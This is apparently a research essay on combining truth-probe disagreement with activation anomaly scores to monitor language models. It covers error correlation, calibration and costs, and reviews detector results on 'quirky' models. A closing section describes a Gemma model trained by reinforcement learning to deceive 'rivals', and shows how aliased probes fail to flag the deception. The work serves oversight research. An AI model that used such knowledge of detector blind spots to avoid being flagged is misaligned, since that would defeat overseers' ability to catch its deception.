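Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of anomalies and wrongly flag 5% of normal inputs, and their errors are independent given whether the input is anomalous. Requiring both to fire catches 64% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 0.25%, while requiring only one to fire catches 96% with a false alarm rate of 9.75%.

Real detectors that read the same activations would probably share some errors. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two alarms within one class of inputs, normal or anomalous, counting an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0. If each alarm fires with probability $p$ in that class, then

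$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{either}) = 2p - P(\text{both})$$

If the two alarms have a correlation of 0.5 in each class, both fire on 72% of anomalies and 2.6% of normal inputs. This false-alarm rate is about ten times as high as it would be if the alarms were independent. An independent second detector would fire on only 5% of the first one's false alarms, but at a correlation of 0.5 it fires on 52.5% of them, so requiring both signals removes less than half.

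The correlation among anomalies has the opposite effect, since it makes the second detector more likely to flag an anomaly that the first one has caught. The second detector flags 90% of the anomalies that the first one catches and only 40% of those it misses. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in medicine. Positive correlation between tests among healthy people makes the "both" rule worse and the "either" rule better, and positive correlation among sick people does the reverse.

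Their example shows how wrong the independence assumption can be. Doctors gave 1,309 people the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. Independence would predict about 11 people with two false positives, but there were 63. Independence also predicted that the two tests together would catch 99% of cancers instead of 90%, but the second test caught none that the first had missed. Only ten people had cancer, so this second comparison is very uncertain. Repeating one test is also an extreme case, because anything harmless that affects the first result may well affect the second. Two different detectors should share fewer errors than this, but how many fewer has to be measured.

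Unless the dependence between the two detectors is measured, their individual rates give only bounds on the combined rates. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) uses inequalities that hold under any dependence. Here, they show that the "both" rule must catch between 60% and 80% of anomalies, which is a fairly informative range. The rule's false-alarm rate, which matters most when anomalies are rare, could be anywhere from zero to 5%.

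### Precision when anomalies are rare

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are anomalous. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is anomalous, and a rule catches a fraction $t$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of normal inputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table assumes that one input in 1,000 is anomalous.

| Rule | Anomalies caught | False-alarm rate | Precision |
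|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Both, independent | 64% | 0.25% | 20% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 72% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Either, independent | 96% | 9.75% | 1.0% |
| Either, correlation 0.5 | 88% | 7.4% | 1.2% |

A reviewer who follows a single detector has to examine about 63 flagged inputs for each real anomaly. Requiring both alarms reduces this to about 5 if their errors are independent, but only to about 37 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same general point about attacks on computer systems: when attacks are rare, a detector's false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

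Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate of the "both" rule to 0.49%, almost double the rate under independence, and lowers precision from 20% to about 12%. Correlation also weakens larger panels. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* modelled a panel of 40 blood markers, each of which catches 32% of cancers at a 5% false-alarm rate. With the panel's false-alarm rate held to 1%, it would catch at least 99% of cancers if the markers were uncorrelated, but 94% at an average correlation of 0.05 and 84% at 0.15.

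### Comparing rules at the same false-alarm rate

Requiring both signals gives higher precision, but raising a single detector's threshold also reduces false alarms, so the higher precision alone doesn't justify building a second detector. A fair comparison sets every rule to the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves with variance 1, and anomalies score 2.49 higher on average. Each detector then has the 80% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate used above, and an AUROC of about 0.96. With false alarms held at 0.25%, each rule catches the following share of anomalies.

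| Correlation between scores | One stricter detector | Both | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 48% | 53% |
| 0.97 | 37% | 38% | 38% |

When the detectors' errors are independent, adding a second detector helps a lot, and summing the scores works clearly better than requiring both to exceed their thresholds, which ignores how far each score is from its threshold. At a correlation of 0.97, the second detector adds almost nothing under either rule.

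These are correlations between scores, not between alarms. At thresholds of 1.645, a score correlation of 0.5 produces an alarm correlation of about 0.2 on normal inputs and 0.3 on anomalous ones. The detectors in the earlier example, which had an alarm correlation of 0.5, therefore overlap much more than those in the middle row here.

### The likelihood ratio

The sum is the best possible rule in this example, but not in general. If designers knew how the pair of scores $(u,v)$ was distributed among both normal and anomalous inputs, they could compute the likelihood ratio

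$$\Lambda(u,v) = \frac{p(u,v \mid \text{anomalous})}{p(u,v \mid \text{normal})}$$

and flag an input when the ratio is high. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more anomalies. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, apply this to medical screening. They show that the probability of disease given all the test results, which rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, is the best combination at every false-alarm rate.

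With bell curves, the calculation is simple. Let anomalies score $a$ higher on the first detector and $b$ higher on the second, and let both scores have variance 1 and correlation $r$ in each class. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, give the best weights for the two scores:

$$w_1 = \frac{a - rb}{1-r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{b - ra}{1-r^2}$$

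The weighted total, rescaled to have variance 1, then separates the two classes by $D$, where

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2rab + b^2}{1-r^2}$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the average normal input and the average anomalous one. If each detector alone has separation $a$ and their scores have correlation $r$, then $D = a\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$. With $a = 2.49$, combining the detectors raises the separation to 3.52 if the scores are uncorrelated, but only to 2.87 if their correlation is 0.5.

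Now suppose $b = ra$. The second weight is zero, and

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2r^2a^2 + r^2a^2}{1-r^2} = a^2$$

so the second score adds nothing. It need not be a bad detector. With $a = 2.49$ and $r = 0.8$, this happens when $b$ is about 1.99, which gives the second detector an AUROC of 0.92 on its own. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, describe a real case of disappointing additions. Researchers added 27 markers to CA-125, the main blood marker for ovarian cancer. Many of the 27 were good predictors on their own, but together they failed to improve prediction substantially.

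Conversely, a score that can't detect anomalies on its own may still help. If $b = 0$, then $D^2 = a^2/(1-r^2)$, which is larger than $a^2$ whenever the scores are correlated. Suppose the second score measures only how hard a question is, and its correlation with probe disagreement is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the difficulty score from the disagreement score removes part of the disagreement that comes from difficulty. At a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, this would raise the share of anomalies caught from 37% to 62%. The "both" rule would use the difficulty score in the wrong direction, because it would flag a question only if it was hard.

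A weighted sum isn't always the best rule. Bansal and Pepe also modelled a disease with subtypes, in which some patients have a high value only on the first marker and others only on the second. In one version, each marker alone caught 18% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, a weighted sum caught 24%, and the likelihood ratio caught 29%. In this model the likelihood ratio can be high when just one marker is very high, so it behaves more like the "either" rule. The same would apply to a monitor if some lies made the truth probes disagree and others caused unusual activations.

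Developers rarely have enough real anomalies to estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, so they have to guess the weights, and a bad guess can make the detector miss anomalies. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an anomaly raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The sum of the scores has the same distribution for normal and anomalous inputs, so it can't tell them apart. This could happen if a lie makes the truth probes disagree but also makes the activations look more typical than usual.

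### Thresholds from trusted data

Even without examples of anomalies, developers can set a threshold from trusted data. They first train the probes and fit the anomaly score on one part of the trusted set, then run the finished detector on another part, the calibration set. If the calibration set has $n$ examples, and $m$ of them score at least as high as a new input, the new input's conformal p-value is

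$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+m}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 calibration examples score at least as high as a new input, the input's p-value is 0.02. A detector that flags inputs with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. This holds if new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and the scores don't have to follow a Gaussian distribution.

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with fewer than 399 calibration examples could never flag anything at $\alpha = 0.25\%$. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms on every later batch of inputs. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the true false-alarm rate for a given set of 199 examples would usually fall between 2% and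 8%. With 1,999 examples, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of calibration sets, but these catch fewer outliers.

For two detectors, the guarantees depend on the rule:

- If each detector uses level $\alpha$, the "both" rule has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ under any dependence, because every joint alarm is also an alarm from the first detector. The rate is $\alpha^2$ if the alarms are independent on normal inputs, and lower only if they are negatively correlated.
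- The "either" rule needs level $\alpha/2$ for each detector, because in the worst case the two sets of false alarms don't overlap at all and their rates add up.

Both guarantees are special cases of a result by Rüger for combining any number of p-values without assumptions about their dependence. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) describes this result.

The "both" rule guarantees a false-alarm rate of 0.25% under any dependence only if each detector uses a level of 0.25%. One detector alone at that level has the same guarantee, and it catches everything the pair catches and more. In the bell-curve example, one detector would catch 37% of anomalies, and the pair only 14% if their errors are independent. The "either" rule, with each detector at 0.125%, would catch 50%. Requiring both alarms is therefore an advantage only with looser thresholds, which developers can justify only with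 evidence that the two detectors' false alarms rarely coincide.

Trusted data can provide some of that evidence. Developers can run both detectors on the same held-out examples and count how often they fire together, or calibrate the larger of the two p-values as a single score. Neither method assumes independence, but both need many examples. At a joint rate of 0.25%, 2,000 inputs would produce only about five joint alarms, and chance could easily make that three or eight.

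Magesh and colleagues' method falls between the two rules, flagging an input that has either one very strong signal or two moderately strong ones. With two scores, it requires one p-value to be at most about $\alpha/3$ or both to be at most about $2\alpha/3$, and it lowers these thresholds further to allow for unlucky calibration sets. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies the same approach to language models, calibrating on prompts that don't produce hallucinations. The method controls false alarms regardless of how the scores depend on one another, but no method can guarantee a catch rate without some knowledge of what the anomalies look like.

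### From easy inputs to hard ones

If the trusted set contains only easy questions, a conformal threshold offers no guarantee for honest answers to hard ones, because those come from a different distribution.

Suppose both scores are Gaussian with variance 1, and each has mean 0 on easy normal inputs and mean 1 on hard ones. Suppose also that the scores are independent within each level of difficulty. A threshold of 1.645 on one score gives the intended 5% false-alarm rate on easy inputs but 26% on hard ones. Requiring both scores to exceed the threshold gives 0.25% on easy inputs and 6.7% on hard ones, which is about 27 times the intended rate and above even the 5% limit that was supposed to hold under any dependence between the scores. If one hard input in 1,000 is anomalous, precision on hard inputs can't exceed 1.5%, even if the rule catches every anomaly.

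The other rules also fail on the hard questions. An "either" rule calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 31% on them. A rule that uses the sum of the two scores, calibrated to 0.25%, has a rate of 8.2%. The sum rule does worse than the "both" rule because difficulty raises both scores, and the sum includes both increases.

Mixing easy and hard questions also creates correlation. In this example, the two detectors' alarms are independent among easy questions and among hard ones, but their correlation is about 0.08 in an equal mixture because both detectors are more likely to fire on hard questions. A calibration set of only easy questions would show no correlation, which would make the detectors look ideal to combine.

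The correlation within a class can change too. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* varied only the correlation between two risk factors in simulated populations, keeping their averages and spreads fixed. The combined model's AUROC fell from 0.795 at a correlation of −0.1 to 0.770 at 0.2. So checking each detector separately on hard inputs isn't enough to predict how the pair will perform.

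The direct remedy is to calibrate on hard inputs that there is good reason to trust, with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. These could be old forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, or difficult problems whose answers are easy to check. But a model can reach a correct answer in an abnormal way, and trusted examples are likely to be scarcest for the hardest questions, where monitoring matters most.

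### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The choice of rule also depends on costs. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, a monitor minimises the average cost by flagging an input when

$$\Lambda > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_f}{C_m}$$

Suppose each detector catches 80% of anomalies and falsely flags 5% of normal inputs, their errors are independent, and one input in 1,000 is anomalous. If both detectors raise an alarm, the likelihood ratio in favor of an anomaly is 0.64/0.0025 = 256. If only one does, the ratio is only about 3.4, because the lack of an alarm from the other offsets much of the evidence. If neither does, the ratio is about 0.04. Together with the base rate, these ratios determine how much worse a missed anomaly must be than a false alarm for each flagging policy to be the best choice.

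| Cheapest policy | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, independent errors | Same, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | Below 4 | Below 36 |
| Flag if both fire | 4 to 297 | 36 to 297 |
| Flag if either fires | 297 to 22,500 | 297 to 7,700 |
| Flag everything | Above 22,500 | Above 7,700 |

The "both" rule suits a monitor with time-consuming reviews and moderately harmful misses. If a false alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes, the "either" rule becomes the better choice once a miss does more harm than losing about 50 hours of work. A missed attempt to disable a company's safety monitoring could easily do more harm than that. Correlation between the signals doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces alarms from only one signal by the same proportion among normal and anomalous inputs. But it narrows the range in which either of the two rules is worth using.

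The "both" rule can also save compute, because a monitor can run the less compute-intensive detector first and the other only on inputs the first one flags. In this example, the second detector would process just 5% of inputs, and the final decisions would be the same. That would make a slow anomaly score, such as one that needs gradients for each input, much more practical. The "either" rule saves far less, since the second detector must run on every input the first doesn't flag, which is about 95% of them.

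In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, no detector worked well across all models and tasks. They think anomaly detection may already suit low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better evaluations. One use they have in mind is finding suspicious training examples for developers to investigate or discard. A false alarm there may lose only one good example, so the "either" rule could be acceptable even if few of its flags are correct. In a deployed system where every flag stops an agent's work until a person checks it, the same rule would interrupt nearly one normal action in ten.

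## What combining detectors added, and whether they fail together

EleutherAI tested several combined detectors on quirky models, and none had a higher average AUROC than the best single detector. But the way it combined scores may have hidden a gain, and the results don't show whether the detectors failed on the same inputs.

### Merging features and averaging scores

The tests used Mistral 7B with varied names. Each combination paired raw activations with features from attribution patching. These were either the estimated effects of interventions on the model's output or probe shift, which compares those effects with the effects on a probe. There were two ways to combine them:

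- A merge joins the two feature vectors into one longer vector, then computes a single Mahalanobis distance.
- An ensemble computes a separate Mahalanobis distance for each feature vector, then averages the two distances.

In principle, a merge can flag an input whose activations and effects are each ordinary but rarely occur together. An ensemble can miss this input because it only combines two separate distances, both of which are ordinary.

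The table gives AUROCs with scores combined across layers. Only some of the published averages include the squaring dataset, so the third column shows averages recalculated over the nine datasets that all six detectors share.

| Detector | Published average | Nine shared datasets | NLI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.568 |
| Probe shift | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.893 |
| Probe shift and activations, ensemble | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
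| Effects on output | 0.805 | 0.790 | 0.908 |
| Effects and activations, merge | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.468 |
| Effects and activations, ensemble | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.909 |

On average, every combination did better than the weaker of its two parts but worse than activations alone. EleutherAI concluded that combining activations with estimated effects did not significantly improve detection.

A better combination might have improved results on the NLI questions, where activations were barely better than guessing but effects on output worked well. A monitor that used the better of these two detectors for each dataset would have an average AUROC of 0.909, and its whole advantage over activations alone would come from NLI. But choosing the better detector for a new task would require labelled anomalies, which a monitor usually lacks.

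The merge did slightly better than activations on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, with an average AUROC of 0.869 against 0.856. Almost all of this gain came from SciQ's science questions, where the merge raised the AUROC from 0.419 to 0.757. It did worse than activations on NLI and sentiment. SciQ also had an extreme reversal of labels between easy and hard questions, so this is weak evidence of a real gain.

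### Unequal scales and weights

The ensembles mostly behaved like the patching-based detectors, and the merge mostly behaved like the activation-based one. On multiplication, for example, the merge and the activation-based detector both had an AUROC of 1.000, while the ensemble had 0.896, close to the 0.876 for effects on output.

Differences in scale could explain both patterns. On trusted data, each feature adds about 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance on average. A layer of Mistral has 4,096 activations but only 32 attention heads, so the attention-head effects would supply less than 1% of a typical squared distance when the two sets of features are merged. In the ensemble, the distance that varies more has more influence on the average, even if it is less accurate. EleutherAI describes a plain average and mentions no rescaling.

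Suppose two detectors have independent, bell-shaped scores. The first detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies score 3 higher on average. The second detector's scores have a standard deviation of 10, and anomalies score 5 higher on average, which is half a standard deviation.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First detector | 0.983 |
| Second detector | 0.638 |
| Plain average | 0.713 |
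| Average after rescaling both to the same spread | 0.960 |
| Best weighted sum | 0.984 |

The plain average performs much worse than the first detector alone because the second detector's noise dominates the average. Rescaling the scores recovers most of the loss, but equal weights still give the second detector too much influence. With the best weights, the combination performs very slightly better than the first detector alone. Poor performance from a plain average is therefore poor evidence that combining two signals can't help.

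EleutherAI also combined probe shift with activations. On the addition task, the combined single-layer detectors had an average AUROC of 0.243, compared with 0.900 for activations alone and 0.940 for probe shift alone. An AUROC this far below 0.5 suggests a numerical problem, perhaps in inverting the covariance matrix, rather than a real conflict between the signals.

Giving the detector unlabelled test inputs helped far more than adding a second kind of feature. EleutherAI's "quantum entropy" score rescales activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most. It raised the average AUROC on the nine datasets from 0.871 to 0.936, including from 0.568 to 0.814 on NLI and from 0.687 to 0.975 on sentiment. The score suits a developer who reviews a large batch of past inputs, but it can't stop the first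 anomaly. All the anomalies in these datasets come from a single faulty rule, so the score may also work less well elsewhere.

### Detectors that succeed on the same tasks

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by plotting their AUROCs against one another, with one point for each dataset and layer. They used the Mahalanobis distance on activations as the reference and found these correlations:

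- 0.97 with the local outlier factor on activations.
- 0.99 with a detector that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The detector counts active features that were never active on trusted data.
- 0.60 with the local outlier factor on effects on output.

A dataset and layer that suited one activation-based detector usually suited the others. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

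These correlations compare AUROCs across tasks, so they don't show whether two detectors err on the same inputs. If two detectors both have AUROCs of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.60 on three datasets, the correlation between their AUROCs is 1. Adding their scores would still raise the AUROC on the second dataset from 0.80 to 0.88 if the scores were independent and normally distributed within each class, but would change nothing if the scores were identical. The formula for the gain from combining scores uses the correlation between scores on individual inputs of the same class, so the cross-task correlations of 0.97 and 0.60 can't be used in it.

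The lower correlation for effects on output is still a reason to look more closely. In several cases, activation-based detectors did no better than guessing while detectors using these effects did modestly better. The reverse was much less common, even though the detectors using effects did worse overall. But Johnston and colleagues report that naively combining the two kinds of detector did not improve results. Their table of average scores doesn't include a combined detector, so the evidence for this is mainly the earlier results from EleutherAI.

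### Small differences between contexts

Detectors that use activations may succeed on the same tasks because they all depend on how far apart the model places Alice-type and Bob-type prompts. Johnston and colleagues measured this class separation as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the two $\mu$ terms are the average activations for each type of prompt, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the activations across both types. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception, perhaps because of its label reversal.

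A simple model gives similar limits. It assumes that a layer has 4,096 independent, normally distributed activations with equal variance. At $S = 0.01$, the two averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a classifier that knew the direction between them could separate the prompts almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all 4,096 directions, and random variation in the other directions nearly hides the gap, so its AUROC is only about 0.63. At $S = 0.1$, its AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations are correlated and vary much more in some directions than in others, so the close match with the observed limits may be partly luck.

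A detector that uses only a few truth probes ignores most directions in activation space, so it could detect a small change that a distance over all the activations would miss, provided the change affects something the probes measure.

### Failing together on Llama

For Llama 3.1 8B, many detectors failed on the same task. The table averages AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues over the detectors that learned only from trusted examples, with scores combined across layers. For Llama, it also gives the best AUROC among these detectors.

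| Dataset | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic sets | 0.902 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The low scores on hemispheres, NLI and SciQ are unsurprising, since Llama never learned Bob's rule there. The low scores on the population questions are more worrying, because Llama did learn the rule for them. On these questions, AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.58 for detectors using activations, effects on output, probe shift, sparse-autoencoder features or a normalising flow, which is a learned, reversible transformation of the activations into a simpler distribution. Averaging these scores would probably have achieved little.

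Detectors that use different features can still provide much the same evidence. EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance gave nearly the same result on each dataset whether it was computed on raw activations or after the normalising flow.

Outside arithmetic, Llama's quirky behaviour was weaker than Mistral's. Llama was less confident in its answers, and on Bob's prompts it still gave considerable weight to the correct answer. EleutherAI found that this weaker behaviour explained only part of the poor detection. It called the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect.

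### Why unconnected detectors can fail together

Two detectors can make the same errors without sharing code, features or training data, because some inputs may be hard for both. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority would almost never fail at the same time.

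Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a simple reason to doubt this. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programs that competent teams might write that would fail on input $x$. If two programs come independently from this population, the probability that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

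The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is the variance in difficulty. Overall independence therefore requires every input that occurs to be equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails together on 26% of tosses (0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36), more than the 25% you would get by multiplying their overall rates, even though neither coin affects the other.

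The same calculation applies to anomaly detectors if $\theta$ is the probability that a detector misses an anomaly. Suppose half of all anomalies are easy, with a 2% chance of a miss, and half are hard, with a 38% chance. The average miss rate is 20%, so each detector catches 80%. Two detectors both miss 7.2% of anomalies, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.2.

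A small group of difficult inputs can have an even larger effect on false alarms. Suppose 95% of normal inputs have a 2% chance of triggering each detector, the other 5% have a 62% chance, and the detectors fire independently within each group. Each detector's false-alarm rate is 5%, but both fire on 1.96% of normal inputs, almost eight times the 0.25% expected if they were independent overall. A few odd but honest questions could therefore account for most of the joint false alarms.

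Shared failures remain a problem even when average reliability is high. In an invented example from Eckhardt and Lee, about 99% of inputs cause no programs to fail, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on about one input in 5,000, but two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. To reduce the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, a developer would need 17 programs instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

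### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to process simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

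Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million further test cases and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

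The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine also failed on all 323. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

Most of the shared faults were subtle mistakes about the problem. Four programmers assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Working separately couldn't prevent mistakes that came from the same gap in understanding.

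The experiment shows that separate development is not enough to justify assuming independence. It tested only one small program, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result might not extend to others. It also doesn't show how strongly two anomaly detectors depend on each other. But two detectors that read the same model and learn from the same trusted examples have even more in common than the students did.

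### When different methods find different inputs hard

Shared difficulty is less of a problem if the two methods struggle with different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ measure the difficulty for the two methods, then

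$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than if the methods failed independently. With a single method, the second term is a variance, so it cannot be negative.

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied this to ways of finding faults, which is closer to anomaly detection. Their data came from an experiment in which 27 students read the code of two railway signalling programs and 36 others tested how the programs behaved. Each program contained eight deliberate faults. The table gives the share of faults each person or pair would be expected to miss.

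| Who looks for faults | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The covariance was slightly positive for the first program (0.0040) and negative for the second (−0.0381). In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of code readers missed one fault, while 81% of code readers and 28% of testers missed another. In both programs, a mixed pair did better than two people using the same method, even where the covariance was positive. The covariances are rough estimates because each program had only eight faults.

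Truth-probe disagreement and anomaly scores could plausibly be negatively correlated among anomalies. When Bob's rule gives the right answer, truth and output match, so the probes may agree while the activations still reflect the Bob context. On another prompt, Bob's rule might give a false answer that makes the probes disagree while the activations stay close to those on trusted data. But if the model barely represents the difference between the contexts, both signals could be weak.

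Among normal inputs, the covariance is more likely to be positive, because hard questions can raise both signals. Covariance that is negative among anomalies and positive among normal inputs would favour flagging an input when either alarm fires. This is a guess, since none of the experiments above compared the two signals input by input.

### Measuring the overlap directly

The difficulty model describes averages over all the detectors that could have been built, so it can't settle whether a particular pair will fail together. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two specific programs may fail on entirely separate inputs even if the average pair does not. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that assessors need to establish how much dependence there is, and that this is hard.

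For quirky models, the measurement would be fairly simple:

1. Train the truth probes and fit the anomaly score on trusted data, then set both thresholds on a separate trusted sample.
2. Run both detectors on test inputs that are known to be normal or anomalous, and save both scores for every input.
3. Count how often both alarms fire, only one fires, or neither fires, separately for normal and anomalous inputs.
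4. Repeat the counts for each dataset and level of difficulty.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Inputs | Both fire | Only disagreement | Only anomaly score | Neither | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 anomalous | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 640 |
| 10,000 normal | 150 | 350 | 350 | 9,150 | 25 |

Each detector here catches 80% of anomalies and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If their errors were independent, the second detector would catch 80% of the anomalies the first one missed and repeat 5% of the first detector's false alarms. Instead, it catches only 50% of those anomalies and repeats 30% of the false alarms. Neither of these overlaps can be calculated from the detectors' separate AUROCs.

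Counting normal and anomalous inputs together would be misleading, because correct alarms raised by both detectors could be mistaken for evidence of shared errors. If the same two detectors were independent within each class, their alarms would still have a correlation of about 0.58 across a test set of 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous inputs, because both detectors fire more often on anomalies.

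The anomalous inputs also need to be split into those where Bob's rule gives a false answer and those where it happens to be right. An anomaly score should respond to both, but probe disagreement may be useful only on the false answers. This difference is one of the main reasons to expect the signals to complement each other, and an average over all Bob prompts could hide it.

Two copies of the same detector, trained on different samples of trusted data, would be a useful baseline. If probe disagreement and the anomaly score overlap as much as two copies of the anomaly score do, the second method adds no useful diversity. With 20,000 normal inputs, independent detectors would usually produce between 36 and 64 joint false alarms, so a doubling would be detectable. If many prompts share a template or a name, their errors may cluster, which would increase the uncertainty.

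Neither EleutherAI nor Johnston and colleagues report these counts, and their combined detectors don't include truth-probe disagreement as a separate signal. Their datasets would suit the test well, because the name in each prompt shows whether the prompt is normal or anomalous. The measurement should cover more than one model. On the population questions, several detectors that worked well on Mistral did little better than chance on Llama, and the overlap between their errors could change just as much.

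## When truth probes agree and are wrong

When every probe makes the same mistake, the probes don't disagree, so a detector that requires both probe disagreement and an anomaly alarm won't flag the input. Several 2026 studies tested truth and lie probes in conditions that could cause shared mistakes. None of them computed a disagreement score or fitted an anomaly score to trusted data, so applying their results to combined detectors is partly inference.

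### Aliasing

Jayabahu uses "aliasing" to mean that two properties have the same value on every training example. For example, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match on the ally trials of the ally-and-rival game. Suppose three probes are trained on ally trials and all learn to predict the prescribed answer. The table gives invented log-odds that the bit is 1.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Variance |
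|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −2.6 | −2.9 | 0.03 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.7 | 0.02 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.03 |

All three probes are right on both ally trials and confidently wrong on both rival trials. Any variance threshold low enough to flag a rival trial would also flag both ally trials. A Mahalanobis distance computed from the probe outputs wouldn't help, because the outputs on each rival trial look like those on an ordinary ally trial with the opposite bit.

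Jayabahu measured something close to this in Gemma 2 9B, after reinforcement learning had trained the model to deceive rivals. The model gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three training runs. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so the same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed false answer. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, with about twice as many examples, reached 1.000 for the true bit, so the activations still contained information about it.

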